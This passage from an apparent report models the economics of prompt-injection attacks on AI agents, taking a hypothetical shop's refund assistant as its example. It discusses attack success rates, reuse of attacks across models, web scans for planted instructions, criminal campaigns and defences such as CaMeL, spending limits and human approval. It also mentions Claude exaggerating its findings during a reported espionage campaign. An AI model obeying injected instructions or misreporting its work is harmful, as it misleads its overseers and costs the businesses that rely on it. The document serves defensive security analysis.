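| GPT-5.6 Sol, injection benchmark | 3.1% | 15 | 20% | 38% |
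| Claude Opus 5, coding | 0.56% | 200 | 32.5% | 67% |
| Claude Opus 5, using a screen | 0.54% | 200 | 7% | 66% |

The figures for Opus 4.5 come from The Decoder's *Claude Opus 4.5 resists prompt injections better than rivals*, and the rest come from Anthropic's system card. All the Opus 5 figures are for the model without safeguards.

The last row shows the problem most clearly. Anthropic's attacker succeeded about 15 times in 2,800 attempts, with every success in the same scenario. About 7.5% of attempts in that scenario worked, and none did in the other 13. If the shop's assistant resembles the weak scenario, an owner who relies on the overall average of 0.54% will underestimate the success rate by a factor of 14.

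Contest results cluster in the same way. Dziemian and colleagues report an attack success rate of 4.82% for agents with tools, with a 95% interval from 4.68% to 4.96%. But a few skilled players disproportionately influenced the results, and people reused attacks that worked, so another contest with different players could easily produce a rate outside that interval.

An attack that repeatedly fails against one model may still work against another. Suppose 500 shops use the same company's assistant, and a certain message gets a $100 refund from either all of them or none. The attacker can find out which by trying it on one shop.

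If each new message he writes has a 1% chance of working at every shop, and writing and testing one costs $2, he will spend about $200 on average to find one that works. He can then collect up to $50,000. If the 500 shops' assistants instead failed independently, each 1% of the time, testing a message at one shop would not help him predict whether it would work at the others. Sending it to all 500 would bring him about $500. The average success rate is 1% in both cases, but a message that works everywhere is worth a hundred times as much once he has found it.

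Real attacks fall in between. Dziemian and colleagues reran 2,679 successful attacks on all the models in the contest. An attack didn't always work again, even on the model it had originally broken. The 44 attacks that had broken Claude Opus 4.5 succeeded between 44% and 81% of the time on the other models. None of the attacks that had broken Alibaba's Qwen3 VL worked on Opus 4.5.

An attacker who beats a robust model can therefore probably use the same attack on weaker ones. The shop's owner should include attacks that have beaten stronger models in her tests, especially if she plans to switch to a cheaper model. Shared weaknesses can also help defenders, because the company supplying the 500 shops may be able to protect all of them with a single fix. The attacker's gain then depends on how many refunds he collects before the company notices.

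### What lowers the cost of an attack

Reusing an attack spreads the cost of developing it over more targets. In the contest, one player made small changes to a single template to produce 63 successful attacks, which together worked in 21 of the 41 scenarios and on nine models. If developing such a template takes $2,000 of labor, using it on 100 targets lowers the development cost to $20 per target.

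Skilled labour may also be cheap. The contest's prizes came to $40,000, or less than $5 for each successful attack. Many players presumably took part for fun or reputation, so a criminal might have to pay more. Kahn (2026), in *AI security company Gray Swan relaunches its red teaming contest*, reports a new contest with $300,000 in prize money.

In the Freysa contest of November 2024, players paid a fee for every message they sent to Freysa, an AI agent that controlled a cryptocurrency wallet and had instructions not to give the money away. Hundreds of messages failed before one won the prize of about $47,000.

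A player who paid $100 for a message would have needed about a 0.2% chance of winning to break even. One success in 500 messages is the same rate, so the average message at that fee would have roughly broken even. If messages had been free, any chance of winning would have made one worth sending, ignoring the player's time. The shop's assistant gives every customer free messages, so an attacker there mainly spends time and risks being noticed.

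AI systems can reduce the time attackers spend on an attack. In November 2025 Anthropic reported on an espionage campaign by a group it called GTG-1002, which it believed was backed by the Chinese state. According to Anthropic, the group used Claude to attack about 30 organisations and broke into a small number of them. Claude did 80% to 90% of the work, while people chose the targets and made a few important decisions. Anthropic also said that Claude sometimes exaggerated its findings, so people had to check them.

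Some outside security researchers doubted that Claude had worked so independently. They also criticised Anthropic for not publishing the technical evidence other defenders would need to check its account or look for the same attackers. The 80% to 90% figure is therefore Anthropic's own estimate of how its product was used. That share of the work also isn't necessarily the same share of the cost, because the remaining tasks may need the most expensive people.

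An owner can allow for this doubt by calculating the attacker's cost both ways. Suppose a campaign against the shop would take a person 100 hours at $50 an hour, or $5,000. If a model does 85% of the work, the remaining labour costs $750. If it does only half, the remaining labour costs $2,500. Suppose also that model fees are $50 and the customer list is worth $2,500 to the attacker. In the first case, he would break even with a 32% chance of getting the list. In the second, he would lose $50 even if he was certain to get it.

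## Checking the estimate against what attackers are doing

If agents are as profitable to attack as the estimates for the online shop suggest, somebody should already be making money by attacking them. Attackers certainly try to influence what AI systems write. There is less evidence that they have started using other people's agents to cause harm directly, and most of that evidence is of attempts rather than losses.

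### What researchers attack

Academic research has shifted towards agents. In their February 2026 survey, Wang and colleagues describe a move towards hijacking what agents do. They classed 30 of the survey's 37 attack papers as attacks on integrity.

Their table supports a weaker claim. It labels only six papers as describing attacks that hijack an agent or its actions. Ten others describe attacks that redirect a model's goal, and six of those target a language model on its own. Another six describe attacks that change a score, such as the one an automated reviewer gives an academic paper. A false score is still text, so the attacker gains only if an editor or a program acts on it.

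Nine of the 37 papers also assume that the attacker can see inside the model, which a stranger attacking the shop's assistant couldn't do. And a researcher can publish a clever attack that would lose money for a real attacker.

### Three measurements of the web

Most of the evidence about real attempts comes from public web pages, because anyone can search them for instructions aimed at AI systems.

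In *Indirect Prompt Injection in the Wild*, Khodayari, Acharya and colleagues (2026) searched about half of the October 2025 collection of Common Crawl, a public archive of web pages. They added about 3,300 results from two services that scan the internet for connected computers. They looked for 3,963 phrases typical of prompt injection and found 31,206 matches. Many came from tutorials and news articles about injection, so the researchers reviewed the matches, grouping similar ones. They confirmed 15,387 injections on 11,722 pages, out of 1.2 billion addresses.

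| Aim | Injections |
|---|---|
| Disrupt an AI system, mostly by making it write nonsense | 8,894 |
| Stop AI systems from reusing personal or copyrighted material | 4,093 |
| Find out whether a visitor is an AI system | 3,096 |
| Unclear | 2,632 |
| Promote a product, website or person | 1,521 |
| Obtain secret data | 13 |

Some injections had more than one aim. The first row includes 157 that tried to make a system run commands, for example to delete a database. Together with the 13 that sought secret data, these make up about 1% of the total. Khodayari and colleagues think both kinds mainly targeted customer-support agents. These agents often have access to customer data and payment systems, so even a few such injections could matter to a business like the shop.

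Most of the people who wrote these injections were probably not thieves. About 80% of the injections were in content from the site's own operator, and many seem intended to keep AI systems from copying that content. Many are also fairly old. About two-thirds of the affected pages with an archived copy from a year earlier already contained an injection then.

The researchers also tested whether the injections worked. They chose 100, showed each to 13 models in four page formats, and asked the models to summarize the page. The models followed the injected instruction in 81 of the 5,200 runs, or 1.6%. The highest rate was 8%, for small models given plain text. Commercial models whose code and size are secret followed the instruction in five of 800 runs, or 0.6%.

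That 0.6% is three times the rate at which false refunds from the shop would break even, but the two are hard to compare. The models had no tools, so obeying meant only writing the wrong text. Most injections on the web are also crude, and adapted attacks have done much better in tests. Some models failed to follow the injection only because the page was too long for them to process.

Google also searched Common Crawl's monthly collections of two to three billion pages. It looked for well-known injection phrases, used its Gemini model to sort the matches by intent, and had people review the results. It found mostly pranks, guidance for AI summaries, promotion and attempts to keep AI agents away. A small number of pages contained attempts to obtain data, and some contained commands to delete the files of anyone whose assistant read them. These seemed to be mostly experiments or pranks by individual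 authors. Google saw little sign of the more advanced data-theft methods that researchers published in 2025.

The malicious category grew by 32% between November 2025 and February 2026. Google gives no totals, so this could be a rise from 25 cases to 33, or from 2,500 to 3,300. One website could also change the figure a lot, since Khodayari and colleagues found 2,180 injections on a single host.

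The security company Forcepoint published the results of its own search in the same week. According to Help Net Security's *Indirect prompt injection is taking hold in the wild* (2026), Forcepoint found one page with complete instructions for a PayPal transaction and another that steered payments towards a donation link. Neither company found sophisticated, coordinated campaigns, but Forcepoint saw the same templates on several sites and suspected that the attackers were using organised tools.

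In March 2026, Unit 42 published figures from its telemetry, the data that its security systems collect about web pages. The most common aim was to make the AI produce irrelevant output (28.6%), followed by destroying data (14.2%) and getting past AI content moderation (9.5%). Unit 42 concludes that attackers are actively using indirect injection. But it rated the severity of each case by what the attacker seemed to want, because it had little information about which attacks worked.

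### Why the figures can't be combined

The studies by Khodayari and colleagues and by Unit 42 give very different pictures of the same web:

| Share of injections | Khodayari and colleagues | Unit 42 |
|---|---|---|
| Asked for nonsense or irrelevant output | 55% | 28.6% |
| Tried to destroy data or run disruptive commands | 1% | 14.2% |
| Were visible to a human reader | 2% | 37.8% |

At least part of the gap between the two studies probably comes from how they counted rather than from changes in the web. Khodayari and colleagues searched an archive for set phrases and counted website owners' defences along with attacks. Unit 42 reported what its own systems had detected and focused its article on malicious sites. The categories also differ, since a command can disrupt a system without deleting anything.

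An average of 1% and 14.2% would therefore not describe any real collection of pages. We can't weight the percentages by the number of cases either, because Unit 42 and Google give no totals. Adding up the cases would count some pages twice, since Khodayari and colleagues and Google both searched Common Crawl. Forcepoint and Unit 42 may also have found some of the same payment pages.

None of these figures measures how much data anyone lost. A page with instructions for agents to delete a database is at most evidence of intent. Its author may be joking, or may want to scare off companies that copy websites, and probably doesn't know whether any agent that reads the page can delete anything. Unit 42 found one page that combined destructive commands with an attempt to stop AI systems from collecting its content.

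To estimate the harm, we would have to know who reads these pages. Suppose AI systems read each of 150 such pages 100 times a month, 1% of those systems have permission to delete something valuable, and 1% of those obey. The pages would cause about 1.5 deletions a month. If only one system in 10,000 has that permission, the pages would cause one deletion every five or six years. These figures are invented, but the same number of pages could cause very different amounts of harm depending on what their readers have permission to do.

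### What web scans miss

Attackers can put their instructions in places other than public web pages. Public crawls don't include email, private documents or posts behind a login, and they are a poor way to monitor software repositories. Google's scan also left out most social media. The attacker who took cryptocurrency from the wallet linked to Grok used a post on X, and the attack on Cline probably began with a problem report on GitHub.

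Email filters may miss injections too. Darktrace's *Testing a Prompt injection Attack Against an Enterprise AI Agent* (2026) describes an email aimed at a company's agent that contained no malware or malicious links and came from a sender with no bad reputation. A filter that relies on those signs would let it through. Darktrace says its product caught the email because the language and context were unusual, but the company was testing a product it sells.

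Searching for known phrases also misses false statements that contain no instructions, such as a courier's note that wrongly reports a parcel lost. Khodayari and colleagues found that 99% of the injections were direct attempts to replace the model's task, partly because many of their search phrases were commands to ignore earlier instructions. In the tests on trading agents, false market information worked far more often than attempts to override the agent's instructions, so the scans would have missed the more successful kind of attack.

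The average rate across the web is also a poor guide to the risk for a particular shop. Khodayari and colleagues found injections on about one Common Crawl page in 124,000. If the shop's assistant read 10,000 random pages a month, it would encounter an injection about once a year, and one designed to obtain secret data or run commands roughly once in 80 years. But a dishonest seller puts his injection in a product description, which the assistant reads every time a customer asks about the product.

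### What criminals discuss

Criminals' discussions give another indication of what interests them. Bitsight studied posts on 16 underground forums from February to August 2026. Help Net Security reports that mentions of AI agents, indirect prompt injection and MCP, the standard for connecting models to tools, rose by 67%. Jailbreaking was still the largest topic, and mentions of it grew by about three-quarters, so its lead over agents and injection widened.

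The 67% combines two interests, because someone who mentions an agent may want to hijack a company's agent or run his own. Several of Bitsight's examples involve people running their own agents. One forum member used an agent to find a flaw in a program, and another used one to break into a company's account on Notion, a service for shared documents. Bitsight says in a summary of a separate report that criminals increasingly want private prompts, uncensored models, access to AI services, coding agents and stolen AI assets. Most of these would help a criminal use AI for his own work.

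That may explain why jailbreaking is so popular. Jailbreaking the shop's assistant gets a criminal little that he couldn't get elsewhere, but jailbreaking a capable coding agent could help him break into computer systems. So we can't conclude from the interest in jailbreaks that criminals only care about text.

Mentions of ransomware fell by 49% over the same period, probably in part because of police action and moves to private channels, so the fall doesn't show that ransomware attacks halved. A rise in mentions of agents is equally weak evidence that attacks on them have increased.

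According to Help Net Security's *Agentic attack chains advance as infostealers flood criminal markets* (2026), Flashpoint counted about 362,000 criminal discussions of AI in November 2025 and roughly 6 million in December. Attacks are unlikely to have increased sixteenfold in a month, as the discussions did. The article also gives a total of over 1.5 billion discussions, but twelve months at December's peak would produce only 72 million, so the total must cover a much longer period or count something else. Ian Gray, Flashpoint's vice president of intelligence, considered the surge meaningful but said widespread use had not yet arrived. Many criminals were still struggling to connect separate tools into one reliable system.

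### Reported losses up to December 2026

Attackers have caused some direct harm through other people's agents, as in the theft through Grok and Bankrbot and probably the Cline compromise. The attackers who asked agents for $3 payments aren't known to have succeeded. These cases are too few to show how often such attacks happen.

Criminals have reportedly done much more with their own agents. *Hackerul care a spart peste 100 de site-uri cu AI*, a Romanian news article, summarises a Reuters investigation from October 2026. A hacker used AI agents to target more than 1,200 websites and broke into sites belonging to over 100 companies. The security researcher Snorre Fagerland estimated that the AI cost about $5,000, or $50 for each successful attack. It isn't clear what the hacker gained. Deere, the tractor maker, had no indication that he reached sensitive information, and SharkNinja said he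 had affected only a separate site for product support.

The security startup Straiker reported a larger campaign against financial institutions in Latin America. It says a gang called CyberCartel used agents running on Claude, Grok and Moonshot's Kimi to collect passwords and get into customers' bank accounts. Tom's Hardware's *CyberCartel hacking gang used Claude and Grok AI agents to automate attacks* says in its full headline that the gang stole passwords and details from over 400 institutions. But Business Today's *AI agents powered by Claude, Grok, Kimi allegedly target 400 banks* explains that 400 is the number of targets, and that the gang didn't necessarily break into all of them. Nobody has independently verified the findings across all the alleged targets.

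In November 2026 CERT-In, India's national cybersecurity agency, warned of attacks that used trusted business workflows to trigger unauthorised payments at financial and technology firms. The warning can't be counted as evidence that anyone hijacked a victim's agent, although the attacks sound much like the diverted invoice at the shop. The Hacker News' *AI-Assisted Cyberattacks Trigger Unauthorized Payments at Indian Banks and Fintech Firms* (2026) calls them "AI-assisted", which describes the attackers' methods.

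So attackers have moved from producing text to causing harm directly, but the larger reported campaigns mostly involve agents that the criminals run themselves. These campaigns are not evidence of how often attacks on the shop owner's assistant would succeed, because nobody had to manipulate an agent like hers.

### Why there are more demonstrations than recorded losses

Researchers keep showing that they can hijack agents, but Google saw few serious attacks in its scan. In Google's cost-benefit explanation, attackers used to regard indirect injection as exotic and difficult, and the AI systems they compromised often couldn't carry out harmful actions reliably. In the formula for the attacker's expected gain, C was high while p and V were low. Google expects more and better attacks soon, because agents can now do more and attackers are using agents to reduce their costs.

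This account is reasonable, but the web scan doesn't test it. The gap between demonstrations and recorded losses has at least four possible causes, and each would leave different evidence.

| Possible reason | Evidence that would support it |
|---|---|
| Cheaper crimes still pay | Criminals who know how to hijack agents keep using stolen passwords, and change methods when passwords stop working |
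| Few agents hold valuable permissions | Losses are concentrated among agents that can move money or publish software |
| Attacks are unreliable | Agents' logs show many serious attempts and few successes |
| Thefts go unnoticed | Someone uses fake records or keys that an owner has planted where only her agent can read them |

Criminals have cheaper options. Flashpoint found that password-stealing malware infected 11.1 million machines in 2025 and gave criminals 3.3 billion stolen credentials and other records, according to Help Net Security. Some are session cookies, small files that keep a browser logged in. A thief with one can use the victim's account without fooling a model or even knowing the password. The hacker who spent $50 per successful attack also had a cheap method. Flashpoint put the average price of access to a company's network at $439 in the first half of 2026, so if he could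 sell his access for a quarter of that, he would more than double his money.

This is probably the best-supported reason for the small number of losses overall, but it offers an individual owner little protection. If the shop protects its staff accounts well but its assistant is easy to fool, the assistant may be an attacker's easiest way in.

The evidence about permissions is mixed. Fong writes in *Rogue AI agents in bank accounts spark Wall Street security crackdown* that several large American banks found AI agents logging in with passwords customers had given them. Some of the agents attempted unauthorised transactions, and the banks responded by making automated logins from outside companies read-only. Someone who hijacks such an agent can still read a customer's balance but can't transfer the money. Fong's article is an opinion column, and he doesn't report that attackers had hijacked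 the agents.

Other companies are giving their agents more permissions. Help Net Security's *Enterprises are racing to secure agentic AI deployments* (2026) describes a Cisco report which found that organisations had let agents carry out tasks, read databases and change code. Most organisations planned to use agents, but only 29% said they were prepared to secure them. If losses have stayed low because agents lacked permissions, that protection is disappearing.

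The known losses fit the idea that attackers choose targets by what the AI system is permitted to do. Bankrbot could transfer cryptocurrency, and Cline's agent had a route to the credentials for publishing software. But these losses are unusually easy for outsiders to see, because anyone can inspect most cryptocurrency transfers and public software releases. Similar attacks on private company systems might never become public.

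Unreliability explains less than it might seem to. The injections Khodayari and colleagues tested rarely worked, and most of the models Zscaler tested didn't pay the $3 fee. But attackers in public contests broke every model, and Cisco's attacks succeeded up to 92% of the time in long conversations with eight models that anyone can download. If criminals were trying hard and failing, we would expect them to use the better methods that researchers have published, but Google found little sign of this on the web. Attackers don't seem to have tried very hard on the public web, though they may be using those methods in email or other private channels.

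Unreliability also does little to deter cheap attacks, such as the campaign to get false refunds from the shop. It deters attackers more when each attempt is expensive or could lead the owner to identify them.

The possibility that thefts go unnoticed is the hardest to rule out. The victim's own security software couldn't detect the ShadowLeak demonstration. In a real theft described in the Cisco report, an attacker published a fake npm package that imitated an email connection for agents and secretly copied outgoing messages to an address the attacker controlled.

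Suppose, for illustration, that owners discover only one theft in 20. If thieves have used AI agents to steal data 30 times in some industry, there is a 21% chance that nobody has discovered any of those thefts. A record with no losses would then be weak evidence that the industry is safe. Nobody can calculate the real rate of discovery from discovered thefts alone.

Whether the shop should lower its estimate depends on which explanation is right. If its assistant has few valuable permissions, V should be lower. If attacks on it are unreliable, p should be lower, and the owner's own tests are better evidence of this than the rates for other agents. If criminals have cheaper options, the estimated gain may be correct, but they may still leave the assistant alone for now. If thefts go unnoticed, the lack of recorded losses is no reason to lower the estimate.

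The owner can look for unnoticed thefts by adding a few invented customers to an order-database table that only the assistant uses. She gives each one an email address she uses nowhere else. If a stranger writes to one of those addresses, somebody has probably taken the record. The message alone won't show how, so she would have to check whether the assistant opened the record or someone copied the table with a stolen credential.

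## Reducing what an attacker can gain

The online shop can make attacks on its assistant less profitable by changing any term in the attacker's expected gain, n × p × V − C − L. Each change also makes the assistant less useful or more expensive to run, so the best choice depends on what the shop can most easily do without.

| What changes | Example at the shop | When it is the better choice |
|---|---|---|
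| Fewer attempts (n) | The assistant stops reading product reviews | It can do its job without text from strangers |
| Lower success rate (p) | A filter checks what the assistant reads | It needs both the strangers' text and the permission |
| Lower value per success (V) | The payment service enforces a smaller refund limit | Most honest work fits under the limit |
| Higher cost or risk (C and L) | Sellers pay a deposit, which they lose if they cheat | The attacker has to identify himself |

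### Fewer chances to attack

In the shop example, an attacker spends $200 to plant 1,000 messages, and each success gets him a $100 refund. If only 100 of those messages reach the assistant, his break-even success rate rises from 0.2% to 2%.

This assumes the attacker spends $200 either way. If each message costs him $0.20, he can plant 100 for $20 and still break even at a 0.2% success rate. At 1%, his gain falls from $800 to $80, but he still profits. Limiting the number of attempts also does little to protect something he needs to steal only once, such as a customer list.

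An assistant that isn't allowed to read reviews can't tell a customer that a pair of shoes runs small. The restriction has failed if review text still appears in the assistant's logs, perhaps because a seller copied it into a product description.

### Meta's Agents Rule of Two

Under Meta's *Agents Rule of Two* (2025), an agent that works without supervision should have no more than two of these properties in a session:

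- **A:** It processes input that an attacker may have written.
- **B:** It has access to sensitive systems or private data.
- **C:** It can change something or communicate externally.

The rule builds on Willison's lethal trifecta, but property C also includes making changes, so the rule covers refunds and deletions as well as data theft. If a task needs all three properties in one session, a person must approve the agent's actions, or the developer must find another reliable way to check them.

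Meta gives three examples of agents that follow the rule:

| Agent | Properties | Restriction |
|---|---|---|
| Public travel assistant | A and B | A person confirms every booking or payment, and the agent can't open web addresses it has made up |
| Web research assistant | A and C | Its browser runs in isolation, without the user's logins or private data |
| Internal coding agent | B and C | It reads only material from trusted authors |

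An agent can also switch between combinations during a session. For example, it can search the web first, then permanently lose its ability to communicate before it opens internal systems. An instruction it picked up on the web may still influence it but can't make it send anything out.

The shop's refund assistant has all three properties. It reads product descriptions and couriers' notes (A), opens customer records (B), and pays refunds (C). The owner could remove A by letting the assistant read only the order record and a "lost" or "delivered" field from the courier's system, but then it couldn't deal with a customer who writes that a kettle arrived cracked. She could remove C by having a clerk make the payments. If she removed B, the assistant couldn't handle refunds at all.

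The rule treats a $20 refund and a $20,000 transfer alike, so the owner can use it to see that her assistant needs a check, but not how valuable that check would be. The rule also depends on identifying trusted sources correctly. An agent that reads email only from close friends still has property A if somebody takes over a friend's account. Meta warns that users may confirm actions blindly, and that the rule doesn't cover an agent's own mistakes, excessive permissions or misleading answers.

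### CaMeL: separating the plan from the data

When an agent has to read strangers' text and also needs valuable permissions, its owner can try to make attacks succeed less often. Filters, better-trained models and CaMeL, a system that Debenedetti and colleagues at Google DeepMind published in 2025, all do this. CaMeL limits what an injection can change even if the injection fools a model.

*CaMeLoT* (Nikolaou, Eckhoff and colleagues, 2026) explains the design. Suppose the shop's manager asks an agent to read today's courier notes and refund every customer whose parcel is lost.

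1. A "privileged" model sees the manager's request but none of the notes. It writes a short program that fetches the notes, finds out which parcels are lost and refunds those orders.
2. Ordinary software runs the program and makes the tool calls.
3. When the program needs to understand a note, it passes the note to a "quarantined" model, which has no tools. This model returns only the information requested, such as an order number and whether the parcel is lost.
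4. The software labels each piece of information with its source and who may read it. Before every tool call, it checks the labels against the shop's policies. For example, a policy might forbid sending one customer's address to another.

If a note tells the agent to email the customer list to a stranger, nothing happens, because the program has no step for sending email. The privileged model never reads the note, so the note can't cause it to add that step.

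A note that falsely reports a parcel lost can still get a refund, because the program already includes refunds for lost parcels. A policy could require the courier's tracking record to agree, but someone has to anticipate the need for that check. CaMeL also treats the person making the request as trusted, so it doesn't protect the shop from a customer who types a false claim, though it can protect an honest manager from a dishonest seller.

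*Adaptive Evaluation of Out-of-Band Defenses Against Prompt Injection in LLM Agents* (Narisetty, Kore and colleagues, 2026) reports that CaMeL completed 77% of the tasks in AgentDojo, the public set of simulated tasks that CAISI also used, compared with 84% for an undefended agent. No injection of the kinds CaMeL covers succeeded. CaMeL used about 2.8 times as many tokens as the undefended agent. If the shop's agent handles 1,000 such tasks a month and staff must finish the 70 it no longer completes, at $5 each, the defense adds $350 a month in staff costs on top of the higher model fees.

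The loss can be much greater when the agent can't plan its work in advance. *AgentDyn* (Li, Wen and colleagues, 2026) introduced 60 tasks in which an agent had to change its plan after seeing something new, such as an instruction to log in before paying. Only six of AgentDojo's 97 tasks require this. CaMeL let no attacks through on the new tasks, but it also completed none of them. Another defence, DRIFT, which can adjust its plan, cut successful attacks from 38% to under 1% with GPT-4o, but it also reduced the share of tasks completed when nobody was attacking from 53% to 30%.

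CaMeL suits a request such as "refund today's lost parcels" better than "sort out this customer's problem". It can also make agents that operate a computer's screen generate far more tokens. In *CaMeLs Can Use Computers Too* (2026), output on 17 tasks rose from about 13,000 tokens to 456,000. In *Can CaMeLs Talk?*, Peters-Gill, Semler and colleagues (2026) found that CaMeL's protection doesn't automatically carry over when agents call other agents. They built an extended version that blocked every attack in their tests and only modestly reduced the number of tasks the strongest models completed.

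### The June 2026 evaluation

CaMeL belongs to a group of defences that enforce rules outside the model. In June 2026 Narisetty and colleagues judged this approach promising but unproven, because most published results came from tests against fixed lists of attacks. Such tests had previously made filters and specially trained models look strong. When other researchers adapted their attacks to 12 of those earlier defences, the attacks succeeded more than 90% of the time against most of them.

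Narisetty and colleagues tested only one of the newer defences, Progent, which checks each tool call against rules about what the agent may do. Progent reduced the attack success rate from 25.8% to 4.2%, and an attack that the researchers adapted to it succeeded 2.6% of the time. But Progent also lowered the agent's completion rate under attack from 45% to 27% and required about 15 times as many model calls.

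This is weak evidence that Progent would resist a skilled attacker. The researchers used one small model and one adapted attack, which may have been a poor one. They also work for LaunchSafe, which builds security tools of this kind, and their results haven't been peer reviewed. They didn't test CaMeL.

An owner who relies on making attacks less likely to succeed needs that likelihood to stay low as attackers improve. Limits on what an attacker can gain from a successful attack are more dependable because they hold even if the attacker controls everything the model writes.

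### Narrow and short-lived credentials

The shop's parcel-tracking credential was worth $12,000 to an attacker only because it might also give access to other systems. If it gave access only to parcel locations, it would be worth almost nothing.

OpenAI's *Agent security in the enterprise* (2026) recommends credentials that expire quickly and work only for a particular task and service. Suppose a credential lasts an hour, and a thief steals it at a random point in that hour and tries it at a random time in the next 24 hours. The credential has half an hour left on average when stolen, so the chance that it still works is about 2%. But a short lifetime gives little protection against malware that uses the credential immediately.

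Narrow credentials stop the agent from doing useful jobs that nobody planned for, short-lived ones can interrupt long jobs, and both need upkeep. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* describes a similar problem with sandboxes, which isolate an agent's tools but require someone to configure each new capability. The restriction has failed if staff respond to a series of refused requests by giving the agent full access, or if an expired credential still works, which the owner can check by trying one.

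OpenAI notes that stopping an agent and revoking its credentials are separate operations. Stopping an agent may leave a working token behind, and revoking its credentials may not end a job it has already started, so the shop needs to be able to do both.

### Limits on where data and money can go

If the assistant must read both private records and text from strangers, the shop can restrict where the assistant sends information and money. For example, software could allow messages only to the email address on the customer's order, and the payment service could issue refunds only to the card used for that order.

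The assistant then can't send a gift receipt to the person who received the gift, or refund a customer who has closed her card account, so staff have to handle those cases.

Such a limit fails when data leaves through a permitted place, such as the event in the user's own calendar in the Gemini demonstration. The shop's log of blocked messages wouldn't show a leak through a delivery note, but the shop might discover the leak if someone sent a message to one of the invented customers in its database.

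Google uses limits like these in its Workspace products. Gavish (2026), in *Google Workspace’s continuous approach to mitigating indirect prompt injections*, lists rules that clean web addresses and restrict which tools an agent may use in sequence. Google can change these rules through settings, so it can respond to a new attack faster than if it had to retrain a model.

### Spending limits

A spending limit is a good choice when most honest payments are small. If the shop cuts its limit per refund from $100 to $20, the attacker needs ten successes instead of two to recover his $200, so his break-even success rate rises from 0.2% to 1%. A total limit of $500 barely changes the break-even rate, but it caps his profit at $300, whatever his success rate.

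| Refund limits | Break-even success rate | Gain if p is 1% | Gain if p is 5% |
|---|---|---|---|
| $100 each | 0.2% | $800 | $4,800 |
| $20 each | 1% | $0 | $800 |
| $100 each, $500 in total | 0.2% | About $296 | $300 |
| $20 each, $500 in total | 1% | $0 | $300 |

The smaller refund limit also makes testing easier. To be fairly confident that the success rate is below break-even, the shop now needs only about 300 failed attacks in a row instead of 1,500.

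These figures depend on how the payment service applies the limits. If the $20 limit applies to each payment instead of each order, an attacker can get $100 by having the assistant pay the same claim five times. If the $500 limit resets every midnight without anyone looking at the refunds, he can take up to $5,000 in ten days. The $500 limit has to cover all customers combined, and once it is reached, refunds should stay off until a person has reviewed the ones already paid.

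A daily refund limit can delay refunds to honest customers. If the shop normally pays $1,200 in genuine refunds a day, a $500 limit will stop the assistant every day, and staff will probably raise the limit or stop reviewing refunds properly. If genuine refunds come to $300 a day, only $200 in false refunds can go through before someone checks. But a rival could use up that $200 to delay honest customers' refunds.

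An attack may show up as a cluster of claims just under $20, or as a total that reaches its limit unusually early in the day. The $20 limit has failed if the payment service's records show even one larger refund without a clerk's approval.

### Actions the shop can undo

Some valuable actions, such as sending a customer a replacement coffee machine, don't fit under a small limit. For these, a delay can reduce V. If the shop holds each replacement order for a day and staff cancel 75% of the false ones, a false order for a machine worth $150 to an attacker is worth $37.50 to him on average. For deletions, the shop can hide records for a month before erasing them and keep backups that the assistant can't reach.

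The delay makes customers with genuine claims wait an extra day for their replacements. It also does nothing about stolen data, because the shop can't take back a customer's address once a thief has seen it.

This defence can fail without anyone noticing. If nobody checks the waiting orders, the shop delays every honest customer without stopping any thieves. If staff never cancel an order during the delay but keep discovering false claims afterwards, the defence may be failing.

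### Human approval

Human approval is useful for rare, high-stakes decisions because a person can allow unusual actions that a fixed limit would block. It works much less well when people have to approve routine actions all day.

Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports that users of the coding agent approved 97% of permission requests. Most of the requests were probably safe, so Anthropic ran an experiment with 1,053 paid testers, replacing one request in each session with a clearly dangerous command. Only 13.6% of testers caught it. The rate fell from about 17% early in a session to about 5% after 50 or more requests.

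An automated check blocked 89% of the same commands. Anthropic sells the product that contains this check. The testers weren't working on their own projects, so they may have been less careful than usual. But if the shop's clerk caught 13.6% of false refunds, V would fall only from $100 to $86.40, and the break-even rate would rise from 0.2% to 0.23%.

People make better decisions when they can see what an action will do. In *When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow*, Hossain, Shayoni and colleagues (2026) asked 80 volunteers to judge 12 actions each. The volunteers approved 55% of the unsafe actions when they saw an ordinary approval request, and 24% when the request showed the user's original rule, the exact action, and the combined effect of that action and earlier steps.

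The fuller request took a median of 33 seconds instead of 16, and approval of legitimate actions fell from 92% to 86%. Most of the improvement came from giving people more information. Simply listing the same facts in time order reduced unsafe approvals to 32.5%, and the study was too small to show whether organising them better made a difference.

The clerk's judgement also affects how much the $20 refund limit reduces an attacker's gain. Suppose the assistant can pay up to $20 itself and sends larger claims to the clerk. If he approves 24% of false $100 claims, each is worth $24 to an attacker on average, more than the certain $20. The attacker will ask for $100, so his break-even rate falls from 1% to 0.83%. The clerk has to reject at least 80% of false $100 claims to make the smaller refund the better choice for the attacker.

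Asking a clerk to approve every refund could make it harder to limit what an attacker gains. *Oversight Has a Capacity* (2026) argues that a system that sends a reviewer 500 actions a day can be less safe than one that sends five, because a tired reviewer starts approving without reading. In *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026), user review contributed to the problem in 105 of the 290 reports studied. In 80 of those, users had turned on automatic approval, and in 31 the request didn't explain what the command would do.

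Letting people set rules for an agent in advance doesn't necessarily help them block unwanted actions. Yan (2026), in *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?*, studied 113 people without software backgrounds as they supervised a simulated agent that sometimes exceeded its task. The share of overreach blocked was 20 percentage points lower among those who wrote standing rules than among those who approved every action separately. The rule writers could choose "allow", "ask" or "never" for each kind of action, and chose "ask" for 114 of 140 rules. They personally approved 133 of the 148 unwanted actions that went through.

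The shop should therefore set fixed limits for routine refunds and have the clerk review only the few that exceed them. He needs to see the amount, the payee and the courier's own record. If he approves nearly everything within a few seconds, he is probably not reading the requests.

### Higher costs and risks for the attacker

The shop can also make an attack more expensive, for example by requiring a $1,000 deposit from each outside seller. If a dishonest seller has a 20% chance of being caught and losing the deposit, his expected loss L is $200. This doubles the expected cost of the $200 campaign, so his break-even success rate also doubles, to 0.4%.

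This works best against sellers and customers who need a lasting relationship with the shop. It does little against a stranger who plants text on a public web page, and a foreign spy may not care about the money. Some honest sellers will refuse to pay the deposit. If most false claims come from newly opened or stolen accounts, attackers have found a way to avoid the risk.

### Why a company may do too little

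A company might reject a worthwhile defence because someone else would bear most of the loss. *Why Information Security is Hard* (Anderson, 2001) gives the example of cash-machine fraud. When an American customer disputed a withdrawal, the bank had to prove that she was mistaken or lying. In Britain, Norway and the Netherlands, the customer had to prove the bank wrong, which was almost impossible. Banks in those countries became careless and eventually suffered epidemics of fraud. American banks had much less fraud, although they spent less on security.

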